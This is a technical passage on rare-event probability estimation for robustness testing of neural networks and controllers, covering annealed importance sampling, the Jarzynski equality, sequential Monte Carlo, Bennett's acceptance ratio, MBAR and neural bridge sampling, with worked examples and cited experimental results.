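In the linear example, all of these ratios can be computed exactly from the closed form of Z(β) given earlier. For instance, Z(2)/Z(1) is 0.039. To derive the closed form, let y = u·x and split the average at the threshold τ. Below the threshold, the integrand is exp(−β(τ − y)) times the standard normal density of y. Completing the square turns this into exp(β²/2 − βτ) times a normal density centred at β, and the part of that density below τ has mass Φ(τ − β). Successes keep a weight of one and add Φ(−τ). The derivation also shows that, until β gets close to τ, tempering moves the centre of y from 0 to β and leaves the other 783 directions unchanged.

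### Annealed importance sampling

The tester still needs draws from each tempered distribution, and MCMC supplies them only approximately. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, found a way to correct for this with weights. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw x₀ from μ and set the weight w to one.
2. Multiply w by exp(−(β₁ − β₀)V(x₀)).
3. Move x₀ to x₁ with MCMC steps that preserve the tempered distribution at β₁.
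4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next β, up to a last, finite one.

The accumulated weight is

w = exp(−Σ (β_{k+1} − β_k) V(x_k))

and its average over many independent runs estimates Z at the last β. To estimate p, average the weights again but count a run as zero unless it ends in success. The forward chain that Rice and colleagues used for the q-norm is a run of this kind, with the log loss in place of −V.

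As with the path-sampling chain, the average weight has the right mean even if the chain lags far behind its target. The expected total weight in each region of the space defines a weighted distribution, which starts as μ because every weight is one. If it is exp(−βV) μ at some stage, step 2 multiplies it by exp(−(β′ − β)V), which gives exp(−β′V) μ. Step 3 moves the points around but leaves this distribution unchanged. The weighted distribution is therefore exp(−βV) μ at every β, and its total mass, the expected weight, is Z(β). The part that lies on successful perturbations always has mass p, because V is zero there, which justifies the rule for p. Neal proves the result by treating a whole run as one point in a larger space, where w is an ordinary importance weight.

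Moves that barely change the state raise the variance of w. If step 3 never changed the state at all, w would be exp(−βV(x₀)), the same as reweighting draws from the initial distribution in a single step.

As with Zwanzig's formula, the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. Yasuda and Takahashi (2022) derive the equivalent upper bound on the free energy in *Free Energy Evaluation Using Marginalized Annealed Importance Sampling*. For small errors, the shortfall in log Z is half the relative variance, or 0.005 when the relative error is 10%. It can be much larger when a few runs account for most of the total weight.

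Neal tested the method on a single Gaussian peak in six dimensions, using 1,000 runs through 200 distributions. The estimated normalising constant was 0.000236, with a standard error of 0.000008, and the true value was 0.000248. When Neal halved the computing time by using half as many MCMC steps per distribution, the relative variance of the weights rose from 1.12 to 2.18. Using half as many distributions instead raised it to 2.72. For the same computing time, many small increases in β with a few moves each therefore gave a lower variance than fewer increases with more moves each.

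A target with two separate peaks was harder. Only 27 of the 1,000 runs ended in the main peak, which held two thirds of the probability. Those runs had much larger weights, and the estimate came out at 0.000766, close to the true 0.000744. When Neal used only 100 runs, all from the other peak, the estimate was 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020. This was less than a third of the true value, and the error could not be detected from the weights. A batch of 100 runs misses the main peak about 7% of the time. Doubling or quadrupling the number of distributions made little difference, because the main peak was narrow and had almost no influence at small β, when the runs could still move between peaks. A robustness test could miss a small, deep pocket of successful perturbations in the same way.

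### The weight as work

A physicist arrived at the same method independently. Jarzynski, in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences*, considers a system in contact with a heat bath while someone changes an external parameter, such as the volume of its container, in a finite time. The work W that this takes varies from one repetition to the next. At temperature one, the result is

E[exp(−W)] = exp(−ΔF)

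where ΔF is the difference between the equilibrium free energies at the final and initial settings. The equality holds however fast the change is, provided the system starts in equilibrium.

In a robustness test, the energy of a perturbation is βV(x) − log μ(x), and β is the external parameter. Raising β to β′ while x stays fixed adds (β′ − β)V(x) to the energy, and this is work. Moving x while β stays fixed also changes the energy, and this is heat. Salazar (2017), in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, applies the same division to a type of neural network defined by an energy function. Adding up the work over a run gives

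W = Σ (β_{k+1} − β_k) V(x_k) = −log w

so the statement that the average weight is Z(β) is the Jarzynski equality.

Jensen's inequality then implies that the average work is at least ΔF, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. The excess is dissipated work, and it shrinks when the change is slower. The table shows how much it shrinks in the linear example when β rises from 0 to 2 in equal steps, assuming that each MCMC move gives a fresh draw. The true ΔF is 7.51.

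| Steps | Average work | Relative variance of w | Draws for a 10% error in Z(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.51 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 8.01 | 1.7 | 690 |
| 10 | 7.71 | 0.49 | 490 |
| 100 | 7.53 | 0.04 | 410 |

One step is Zwanzig's formula. As the steps shrink, the sum that defines W becomes an integral and its fluctuations die out, so that every run gives nearly the same work:

W → ∫ E_β[V] dβ = −log Z

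This is the path-sampling integral again. Jarzynski derives both formulas as the limits of his equality for fast and slow switching. Neal's analysis suggests using enough steps to bring the variance of log w down to about one, which takes four steps here. That rule is for estimating averages under the final distribution, and the table shows that finer steps still help a little when estimating Z.

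Jarzynski's equality is hard to use when the work varies by much more than the temperature, because a few runs with unusually little work dominate the average. Jarzynski thought this would rule out experiments on large systems. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) examines the resulting bias, which vanishes only as the number of measurements grows without limit. Within that restriction, the equality is widely used, for example in molecular simulations and experiments on single biomolecules (*Fluctuations and Irreversibility*, 2025).

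Neal also worked out that if every coordinate contributes equally and independently to the log weight, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, whereas the computation needed for one-step importance sampling grows exponentially. In a robustness test, V may depend on far fewer directions than there are pixels. Adding pixels to the linear example doesn't change the table, although it may slow the Markov chain that supplies the draws.

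### Adding resampling

Annealed runs never interact, so a run whose weight is near zero still uses as many model calls as any other. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves all N samples, called particles, through the temperatures together. After each increase in β, it discards some low-weight particles and replaces them with copies of high-weight ones. It then resets all weights to one, because the number of copies of each particle now reflects its weight.

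Tit and colleagues combine SMC with gradients. One stage of their algorithm takes the particles from β to β′:

1. Give each particle the weight Gᵢ = exp(−(β′ − β)V(xᵢ)), and multiply the running estimate by the average weight.
2. Keep particle i with probability Gᵢ/G_max, where G_max is the largest weight. Replace each discarded particle with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
3. Move every particle with T rounds of MCMC that preserve the tempered distribution at β′.

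When enough particles succeed, the algorithm stops and multiplies the running estimate by their share.

Sequential Monte Carlo averages the weights within each stage and multiplies those averages, whereas annealed importance sampling multiplies the weights along each run and then averages over runs. Over many stages, this makes a large difference to the variance. Suppose the relative variance of the weights within a stage is 0.11 and the moves are perfect. With N particles and 18 stages, the relative variances of the stage averages add up to 2.0/N. The weight of a single annealed run is a product of 18 such factors and has a relative variance of about 5.7, so the average over N independent runs has a relative variance of about 5.7/N.

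Tit and colleagues state that their estimate of p is unbiased. Strictly, this requires that the series of βs be fixed and that each particle's average number of copies be proportional to its weight. Their algorithm meets these conditions only approximately. For example, if two particles have weights 1 and 0.5, the second should leave 0.67 copies on average, but step 2 leaves 0.5. The discrepancy vanishes as N grows, so it matters little with hundreds of particles.

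Resampling has a more serious drawback when there are several failure regions. It can remove every particle near a region whose weight would have risen only at a later β, and then only a lucky MCMC move can return a particle to that region. Annealed importance sampling would have kept a run there, however small its weight.

### Choosing the next temperature

If β rises too fast, a handful of particles carries all the weight. If it rises too slowly, the algorithm wastes model calls on extra stages. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weights are spread. For a candidate β′ it is

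ESS(β′) = (Σ Gᵢ)² / Σ Gᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all weights are equal and falls to one when a single particle has all the weight. Neal writes the same quantity as N/(1 + the relative variance of the weights). Tit and colleagues pick the β′ at which the ESS is a chosen fraction α of N. The ESS falls continuously as β′ rises, so they find this value by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. The search needs no model calls, because the algorithm has already computed V for every particle.

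In the linear example, 1,000 draws from μ have missing margins with a mean of 4.75 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected ESS after a step from β = 0 to β′ is N · Z(β′)²/Z(2β′), which is very close to N · exp(−β′²) for small β′. It would be 22 for a step to β′ = 2, 368 for a step to 1, 779 for 0.5 and 939 for 0.25. With α = 0.9, the bisection gives β′ = 0.325, where the ESS is 900.

The average weight at β = 0.325 is Z(0.325) = 0.225, which becomes the running estimate. Step 2 then keeps only about 370 of the 1,000 particles, even though the ESS is 900, because it compares every weight with the largest one. The MCMC moves then have to move the many copies to different points. After perfect moves, the particles follow the tempered distribution at β = 0.325, and their average missing margin has dropped to 4.43. The next stage raises β to 0.65 and multiplies the estimate by 0.25, which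 gives 0.056.

The increases in β stay near 0.325 until β approaches τ, then grow as more particles lie at or beyond the boundary and their missing margins vary less. After about 18 stages, β reaches 9.5, or 2τ, where exactly half of the tempered draws succeed. With perfect moves, the relative variance of the final estimate is about 3/N, so 300 particles are enough for a 10% error. That comes to 5,700 draws, compared with 32,400 for splitting with factors of one tenth. If ten gradient moves at two model calls each were enough for a fresh draw, the total would be about 110,000 calls, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling.

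For p = 10⁻¹², the same rule needs about 25 stages. In this example, the number of stages grows roughly in proportion to τ, and therefore to the square root of log(1/p). The number of splitting rounds doubles from 6 to 12.

A high ESS means only that the existing particles have similar weights. In Neal's misleading batch of 100 runs, the weights were reasonably even because all the runs had missed the same peak. Theory also doesn't determine the best α. Tit and colleagues found that values from 0.8 to 0.95 were a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and they recommend tuning α for each network architecture, which requires more model calls.

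### Four samplers compared

Tit and colleagues compared two gradient-based samplers with two that treat the network as a black box:

| Sampler | Intermediate distributions | Proposed moves |
|---|---|---|
| H-SMC | Tempered | HMC, with the number of leapfrog steps tuned during the run |
| MALA-SMC | Tempered | HMC with a single leapfrog step |
| RW-SMC | Tempered | Gaussian random walk |
| MLS-SMC | Hard thresholds | Random walk with uniform steps |

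MALA stands for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. MLS-SMC is the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, run with their code and their setting of keeping a tenth of the samples per round. The first three samplers differ only in their moves, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the gradient. MLS-SMC differs from them in several ways, and on images it also works directly with uniform noise instead of the Gaussian mapping.

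The first test used the linear model, with up to 1,024 particles and 200 runs per setting. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient-based samplers had a lower mean relative error for the same number of model calls, but this advantage disappeared as the budget grew. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly more accurate even with the larger budgets, and RW-SMC did badly. H-SMC and MALA-SMC performed about equally well. The error measure, the average of |p̂/p − 1|, penalizes severe underestimates only lightly, since a sampler that always returned zero would have an error of one.

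The second test added uniform noise to a correctly classified MNIST digit. The exact probability is unknown, so Tit and colleagues computed a reference value from 200 runs of H-SMC with 4,096 particles and T = 200. H-SMC is one of the samplers being compared, but all the samplers approached the reference value as T and N increased. With noise of radius 0.15, MLS-SMC needed T of at least 500 to match the average that H-SMC reached with T = 10, and even then its estimates were more scattered. At radius 0.18, where success is more common, RW-SMC showed less bias but still had a larger spread than the gradient-based samplers.

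Part of the gap at radius 0.15 may come from the settings. For chains of 200 steps or more, the comparison used only 8 or 16 particles, so keeping a tenth of them leaves one or two survivors per round. The results are also averages of log₁₀ p̂, which scatter lowers even when p̂ is unbiased. If p̂ is unbiased and log-normal, and log₁₀ p̂ has a standard deviation of one, the average is too low by 1.15, a factor of 14. Tit and colleagues attribute underestimates of this kind to high variance, with most runs coming out low and a few very high ones making up the difference.

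The comparison with RW-SMC is clearer. At radius 0.15 and small T, RW-SMC's estimates were too low, while both gradient-based samplers came close to the reference with T = 5. The simpler MALA-SMC was slightly more efficient than H-SMC, even though H-SMC could also have used a single leapfrog step, as MALA-SMC does. Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic tuning, which favours settings that move the particles a long way, is far from optimal.

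The last test used ImageNet photographs and two networks, MobileNetV2 with about 3.4 million parameters and ResNet18 with about 11 million. The noise radius was 0.13 for MobileNetV2 and 0.01 for ResNet18, and each setting had 50 runs with 64 to 512 particles. On MobileNetV2, RW-SMC clearly underestimated the probability, and MLS-SMC tended to as well. On ResNet18, MLS-SMC returned zero even with large T and N, while RW-SMC had less bias than on MobileNetV2 but a higher variance than the gradient-based samplers.

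These results show that gradient-guided SMC can run on full-size photographs, which the later attack-based importance sampling of Tit and Furon can't handle. But they cover only one image per network, so they provide little evidence of how often the method works. Gradients help a particle move towards the failure region it is already near, but they don't help it find others. Agreement among runs that follow the same gradients is therefore weak evidence that no other regions exist.

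### Moving samples without a Markov chain

Gradients can also move the samples directly. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) replaces the success indicator with a steep but smooth step and moves a set of samples towards the resulting density. Each sample follows a weighted average of the gradients at all the samples, with nearby samples weighted most, plus a term that keeps the samples apart. Each move is a small invertible map, so the density of the moved samples can be computed from the original density and how much each map stretches or squeezes the space. Ordinary importance sampling with the final samples then gives an unbiased estimate of p.

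Ehre and colleagues tested this on problems with 2 to 1,500 dimensions, and it consistently beat the other gradient-based methods they tried. An ImageNet input has a hundred times as many dimensions as their largest problem. They also note that samplers of this type can lose spread in high dimensions. This is a serious risk here because importance sampling depends on covering the whole failure region.

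For systems that unfold over time, a learned sampler can choose each disturbance based on what has happened so far. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) fits such a sampler to a relaxed version of the distribution of failures. It minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes assigning too little probability to regions where the target has mass. In practice, that penalty can only reflect failures found during training. Sinha and colleagues instead use a series of tempered distributions and estimate the ratio of normalizing constants between each adjacent pair from samples of both.

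## Bennett's acceptance ratio and bridge sampling

Annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo estimate each ratio Z(β′)/Z(β) from draws at β alone. Bridge sampling also uses the draws at β′, which a run already produces for the next stage. In 1976 the physicist Charles Bennett worked out the best way to combine the two sets, which chemists call Bennett's acceptance ratio (BAR). Statisticians know it through Meng and Wong's *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, published twenty years later.

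### The bridge identity

Let q₀ and q₁ be two unnormalised densities with partition functions Z₀ and Z₁, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over draws from each. Choose any function g(x) and consider the integral of g·q₀·q₁. Since q₀ is Z₀ times a probability density, the integral equals Z₀ E₀[g q₁]. By the same reasoning it equals Z₁ E₁[g q₀]. Setting the two equal gives

Z₁/Z₀ = E₀[g q₁] / E₁[g q₀]

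This is the bridge identity. It holds for every g for which the integral is finite and nonzero, so the two densities must overlap. The tester replaces each expectation with a sample average.

The product g·q₀·q₁ is an unnormalised density that acts as the bridge. The numerator estimates the bridge's mass divided by Z₀, the denominator estimates the same mass divided by Z₁, and the unknown mass cancels.

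With g = 1/q₀, the denominator is one and the numerator is the average of q₁/q₀, which is Zwanzig's one-sided formula. With g = 1/q₁, the numerator is one instead, which gives the same formula with q₀ and q₁ swapped. *Warp Bridge Sampling* (2016) also lists the geometric bridge, g = 1/√(q₀q₁), which treats q₀ and q₁ symmetrically.

The choice g = 1/max(q₀, q₁) explains the method's name. Imagine a Markov chain that carries a point x and a label, 0 or 1, for the density currently in force. The physics lecture notes *free energy* set the method up on an enlarged sample space of this kind. A Metropolis move that leaves x alone and switches the label from 0 to 1 has an acceptance probability of min(1, q₁/q₀), and the reverse switch has min(1, q₀/q₁). In the long run, the chain divides its time between the labels in the proportion Z₀ to Z₁, and switches in the two directions are equally frequent.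 Therefore

Z₁/Z₀ = E₀[min(1, q₁/q₀)] / E₁[min(1, q₀/q₁)]

which is a ratio of acceptance rates. Nobody has to run the switching chain, since the acceptance probabilities can be averaged over ordinary draws.

For tempered distributions, this version reduces to Zwanzig's formula. The weight exp(−βV) never rises as β grows, so q₁ never exceeds q₀ and every switch back to 0 succeeds. Bennett therefore multiplied one of the densities by a constant before comparing them, and looked for the best constant and acceptance rule.

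### The optimal choice

Write π₀ = q₀/Z₀ and π₁ = q₁/Z₁ for the normalised densities, and take n₀ independent draws from π₀ and n₁ from π₁. For small errors, the relative variance of a ratio is the sum of the relative variances of its two parts. Working these out gives

∫ g² π₀π₁ c dx / (∫ g π₀π₁ dx)² − 1/n₀ − 1/n₁, where c = π₁/n₀ + π₀/n₁

Only the fraction depends on g. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (∫ab)² is at most ∫a² times ∫b², with equality when a and b are proportional. Apply it with a = g√(π₀π₁c) and b = √(π₀π₁/c), whose product is g π₀π₁. The fraction is then at least 1/∫(π₀π₁/c) dx, and it reaches this minimum when g is proportional to 1/c, that is, when

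g(x) ∝ 1/(n₀π₀(x) + n₁π₁(x))

The best g is one over the density of the pooled sample. Unfortunately it contains Z₁/Z₀, the number we want. Let D(x) = log q₀(x) − log q₁(x) be the energy difference and F = −log(Z₁/Z₀) the free-energy difference. Putting the best g into the bridge identity with n₀ = n₁ = n gives

Σ 1/(1 + exp(D − F)) over the draws from π₀ = Σ 1/(1 + exp(F − D)) over the draws from π₁

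Raising F increases every term on the left and decreases every term on the right, so there is exactly one solution unless the samples don't overlap. (If the sample sizes differ, the unknown to solve for is F + log(n₁/n₀) instead.) Shell (2009) points out in *Other free energy techniques* that a program can't accumulate these averages while it samples, because F is unknown until the end, so it has to store the energies.

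### Six draws by hand

In the linear example with p = 10⁻⁶, the energies of the tempered distributions at β = 1 and β = 2 differ by (2 − 1)V, so D is the missing margin V. Suppose three draws at β = 1 have missing margins of 5.0, 3.8 and 2.6, and three draws at β = 2 have missing margins of 3.6, 2.8 and 1.8.

Start with a guess of F = 3. The terms on the left are 0.119, 0.310 and 0.599, which add up to 1.028. Those on the right are 0.646, 0.450 and 0.231, which add up to 1.327. The left side is too small, so F must rise. The standard update adds the logarithm of right over left:

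F ← 3 + log(1.327/1.028) = 3.256

A further round gives 3.246, and after that the value stays put. The final terms are:

| Drawn at | Missing margin | Logistic term |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| β = 1 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| β = 1 | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| β = 2 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| β = 2 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| β = 2 | 1.8 | 0.19 |

Each set of three adds up to 1.17. The estimate of Z(2)/Z(1) is exp(−3.246) = 0.039, and the exact free-energy difference is 3.254.

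Zwanzig's formula gives 3.37 when applied to the β = 1 draws, and the largest weight supplies 72% of the sum. It gives 2.98 when applied in reverse to the β = 2 draws. A wide gap between the two directions is a warning sign, as it is with the forward and backward path-sampling runs.

### A classifier with one unknown

The same equation comes out of a different problem. Mix the six draws together, hide where each came from, and ask how probable it is that a given x came from β = 2. Bayes' rule with equal sample sizes gives

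π₁(x)/(π₀(x) + π₁(x)) = 1/(1 + exp(D(x) − F))

This is a logistic regression in which everything is known except the intercept, F. Maximising the likelihood of the true labels over F gives Bennett's equation. Shirts, Bair and colleagues (2003) derived BAR this way in *Equilibrium Free Energies from Nonequilibrium Measurements Using Maximum-Likelihood Methods*, and showed that no other estimator that is unbiased in the limit of many measurements has a lower variance. Shirts and Pande (2005) later found BAR significantly better than the free-energy methods in common use.

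Each term in the table is the probability that the fitted classifier assigns to the wrong origin. No term can exceed one, so a single draw cannot dominate the sum as it can with exponential weights.

BAR also works with annealed runs. The tester replaces D with the work W along forward runs, and with minus the work along reverse runs, which go from the higher β back to the lower one. Each reverse run must start from a fair draw at the higher β.

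### How the error depends on overlap

With n draws from each distribution, the minimum variance found above becomes

relative variance = (2/n)(1/I − 1), where I = ∫ 2π₀π₁/(π₀ + π₁) dx

The number I measures overlap. It is one when the two distributions are identical and zero when they share no ground, and the variance then grows without limit. In the linear example, tempering moves the centre of a Gaussian from 0 to β, at least until β gets close to τ ≈ 4.753, so we can calculate the error for two Gaussians of width one. The table gives the total number of independent draws for a relative error of 10%:

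| Distance between centres | Overlap I | BAR | One-sided formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 103 | 172 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 490 | 5,360 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 5,430 | 890 million |

(In the previous section, the one-sided figure for a step from β = 0 to 2 was 4,500, a little lower than here because V can't fall below zero there.) Meng and Wong found that, for a distance δ, the relative variance grows like exp(δ²) for the one-sided formula and like δ·exp(δ²/8) for the optimal bridge.

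These formulas assume many draws. For a limited number, *Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026) proves that a number of draws inversely proportional to the overlap is always enough, whatever the dimension and however heavy the tails of the weights. In the worst case, that many draws are also necessary. The proof of necessity uses three points, A, B and C. One distribution puts 99% of its probability on A and 1% on B, and the other puts 1% on B and 99% on C. Only B is shared, so BAR's estimate is the ratio of the two distributions' counts of draws that land there. With 100 draws from each distribution, in about 60% of runs at least one of the two sets of draws contains no B, and the estimate is then zero, infinite or undefined.

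The draws used for BAR also give an estimate of its error. If S is the common value of the two sums, the estimated variance of F is 1/S − 2/n. In the six-draw example, this is 1/1.17 − 2/3 = 0.19, which gives a standard error of 0.43. With an error that large, the estimate of 3.246 was within 0.01 of the true value by luck.

With little overlap and few draws, the error bar is unreliable too. Micaletto proposes checking it with a quantity called the effective overlap, which for equal samples is (n/2)·I(1 − I). In simulations with continuous distributions, nominal 95% intervals were accurate to within one percentage point once it reached 3.7, and Micaletto suggests a warning whenever the estimated value is below 10. For the six draws it is about 0.24. (A very low value can also mean that the two distributions are almost the same, in which case the estimate is excellent and there is nothing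 to worry about.)

Draws from a Markov chain carry less information than independent ones, and the number needed grows in proportion to the chain's autocorrelation time. A worse problem arises when the chain at the higher β has found only one of two separate regions of successes, because its draws then overstate that region's share of the probability. If the distribution at the lower β overlaps mainly with that region, the overstatement is a constant factor throughout the overlap. Micaletto shows that no method can detect such a constant error from the bridge output.

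### Several distributions at once

In a ladder of tempered distributions, draws at β = 2 carry information about Z(3) and Z(5) as well as Z(1). The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) uses the draws from every distribution to estimate each ratio of Z values. Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, derived it by minimising the variance of all the ratios together, and proved that it reduces to BAR for two distributions.

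Pool every draw from every rung, and let n_k be the number taken at β_k. For the tempered ladder, the MBAR equations are

Z(β_i) = Σ exp(−β_i V(x)) / Σ_k [n_k exp(−β_k V(x))/Z(β_k)]

where the outer sum covers the whole pool. There is one equation per rung. The unknowns appear on both sides, so a program starts from a guess and iterates, holding Z(0) at one.

In molecular simulation, MBAR can take a lot of computation because it requires the energy of every stored configuration under every system. A tempered ladder avoids this because its rungs differ only in the number that multiplies V, so solving the equations takes no model calls beyond those that produced the draws.

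MBAR can also estimate the partition function of a distribution from which nobody has sampled. Let that distribution be μ restricted to successful perturbations, whose partition function is p. Every success has V = 0, so it contributes the same amount to the sum, and the equation becomes

p = (number of successes in the pool) / Σ_k [n_k/Z(β_k)]

This makes sense because a draw at β_k succeeds with probability p/Z(β_k). The formula uses successes from every rung, while the methods in the previous section use only those from the last rung.

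Shirts and Chodera demonstrated MBAR on a DNA hairpin, a short folded strand that an experimenter pulls open with laser light. They used 16 recordings at different forces, each with 50,000 measurements, to estimate the free energy at every extension for one of those forces. Combining all 16 made the error bars more than ten times smaller at the extensions that the recording at that force had sampled poorly.

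They warn that the error formula assumes uncorrelated draws and can severely understate the uncertainty when draws are correlated. Their remedy is to thin each chain until its draws are nearly independent. In *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis*, Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022) instead derive an error estimate for correlated draws that splits into one contribution per chain. In their tests, slow decorrelation on individual rungs added considerably to the total error. A tester could use these contributions to decide which rungs need longer chains.

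### Where the second sample adds nothing

If we skip the ladder and apply BAR directly to μ and the successful perturbations, the successes are useless, even though BAR is the best way of combining two samples. This is true even if an attack or a long MCMC run supplies plenty of successes.

Set q₀ = μ and q₁ = 1{s(x) ≥ 0} μ, so that Z₀ = 1 and Z₁ = p. The energy difference D is zero for a success and infinite for a failed perturbation. Suppose k of the n draws from μ succeed. On the left of Bennett's equation, each of these contributes 1/(1 + exp(−F)) and the other n − k contribute nothing. On the right, all n draws are successes and each contributes 1/(1 + exp(F)):

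k/(1 + exp(−F)) = n/(1 + exp(F))

The ratio of the two denominators, (1 + exp(−F))/(1 + exp(F)), is exp(−F). Therefore

exp(−F) = k/n

BAR's estimate of p is the share of the draws from μ that succeed, which is the plain Monte Carlo estimate. The n successful perturbations do not affect it. With unequal samples the estimate is still k/n₀, however many successful perturbations are added. The general variance formula is consistent with this, since it simplifies to (1 − p)/(pn₀) for these two distributions.

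The reason is that q₁/q₀ has the same value at every success, which is also why reweighting successes back to μ fails.

The same argument applies to multilevel splitting, where each level's distribution is the previous one restricted to higher scores. BAR between two levels gives the share of perturbations that pass the threshold, which splitting already uses. The argument also applies at the top of a tempered ladder, because exp(−βV) equals one on every success, so the last factor is still the plain share of successes. BAR can improve on counting only when the ratio of the two densities varies from point to point where both are positive. Neighbouring tempered distributions meet this condition because their density ratio depends on each perturbation's missing margin.

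### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues built a tester for simulated vehicles and rockets around this idea. Neural bridge sampling uses the tempered ladder, and one round goes as follows:

1. Raise β until the average weight of the current samples has fallen to 0.3, or by less if that would carry the share of failures past a stopping value.
2. Resample in proportion to the weights, and move the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
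3. Train a normalising flow on the moved samples.
4. Estimate the ratio of partition functions from the samples at the old and new β, after passing both through their flows.

When enough samples are failures of the tested system, the method multiplies the ratios together and then by the share of failures.

For step 4 they chose the geometric bridge instead of Bennett's optimum. In the notation used above, and leaving out the flows, the estimate is

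Z₁/Z₀ ≈ (average of exp(−D/2) over the old samples) / (average of exp(D/2) over the new ones)

The simpler formula does not require solving an equation. For the six draws it gives 0.040, compared with 0.039 from BAR. Its relative variance is (2/n)(1/G² − 1), where G = ∫√(π₀π₁) dx is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, another measure of overlap. For two Gaussians, this variance is 11% above Bennett's minimum when they are one unit apart, 40% above at two units, and about four times the minimum at four units. The simpler formula is therefore nearly as precise as BAR when the rungs are close together.

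The usual way to bring rungs closer is to add more, but each extra rung needs more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead increase the overlap by changing coordinates, which statisticians call warping. An invertible change of coordinates leaves the partition function unchanged, provided the density accounts for the change in volume. In the linear example, subtracting βu from every draw at β turns all the tempered distributions into the same standard Gaussian, again until β gets close to τ. The distributions then overlap completely, and one draw from each of two neighbouring rungs gives the exact ratio of their partition functions.

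For a real system, nobody knows the right change of coordinates. Earlier versions of warping, described in *Normalizing Constant Estimation with Gaussianized Bridge Sampling* (2019), shift, rescale and symmetrise the distribution. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a much more flexible map. It turns samples into something close to a standard Gaussian, can run backwards, and computes the change in volume at every point. Training it needs no new simulations because it fits existing samples. To use it, the method passes each sample through its own rung's flow and back through the neighbouring rung's flow, then runs the simulator at the resulting point. This adds two runs per sample and rung to the eight that the Hamiltonian moves take. The Hamiltonian moves also take place in the flow's coordinates, where the distribution has a simpler shape.

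### The error bound

Sinha and colleagues prove that with K rungs above μ and N samples on each, the relative mean-square error (the average of (p̂/p − 1)²) is at most

2KD/N

where D is now a number that 1/G² doesn't exceed for any pair of neighbouring rungs. The result holds in the limit of many samples and of Markov chains that mix perfectly. K is roughly log p divided by log 0.3, which comes to 11 for p = 10⁻⁶.

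Without flows, D can't be large. The weight w that takes a sample to the next rung never exceeds one, so √w is never less than w. The coefficient G equals E[√w]/√E[w], so it is at least √E[w]. Step 1 keeps E[w] at 0.3 or more, so 1/G² is at most 3.3. With the 1,000 samples used in the experiments, the bound is about 0.007 per rung. Over ten rungs it adds up to 0.067, which corresponds to a typical relative error of 26%. A run without flows that has a much larger error must have violated the assumptions about mixing or sample size.

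### Six tests

In the tests, plain Monte Carlo, splitting, the bridge without flows and the full method all used the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000. The first test has two inputs and two separate failure regions with a known total probability.

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Other researchers had formally proved that a neural network controller for it always earns a reward above 90 when the car starts at rest from a range of positions. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which the proof did not cover, and the controller then failed about 16 times in a million.

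The rocket tests use 100 random numbers to describe gusts of wind during a landing, and failure means missing a pad 15 metres in radius. Rocket 1's booster thrusters have 15% of the main engine's force, and Rocket 2's have 10%. In the racing tests, 24 random numbers generate a track, and failure means a reward of 150 or less. The two driving agents have almost the same average reward, 903 and 899.

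The table gives the relative mean-square error over ten trials. The "expected" column is the theoretical value for plain Monte Carlo, (1 − p)/(pN), where N here is the total number of simulations.

| Test | p | Plain, measured | Plain, expected | Splitting | Bridge without flows | Bridge with flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1821 | 2.5 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
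| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2410 | 0.62 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1039 | 0.48 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0865 | 0.059 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0866 | 0.44 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9508 | 1.0 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 |

The racing rows contain only the variance. A race takes up to a minute to simulate, so the reference values come from two million plain runs, which is too few to measure a bias reliably.

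The full method had the smallest error in every test. Its error was smaller than the expected error of plain Monte Carlo by a factor ranging from about 490 on the first test to about 2 on AttentionAgentRacer. For Rocket 1, only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that the failure rate was above the design limit of 10⁻⁵. On the race track, it showed that WorldModelRacer fails less often than AttentionAgentRacer, even though their averages were equal.

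On MountainCar, splitting and the bridge without flows did worse than plain Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the failure region's extremely irregular shape, which makes it hard for a Markov chain to move around. But plain Monte Carlo was also lucky, with a measured error of 0.24 against an expected 0.62 at that budget, which is unremarkable over only ten trials. Splitting and the bridge both had errors slightly below 0.62, so the safer conclusion is that they gained little or nothing over random draws.

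Comparing the measured errors with the error bound also suggests bad mixing. For the bridge without flows, the bound is between 0.05 and 0.07 in all six tests. The measured errors are within the bound on the two-input test and both rockets, but the error is about six times the bound on MountainCar and more than ten times the bound on the race tracks.

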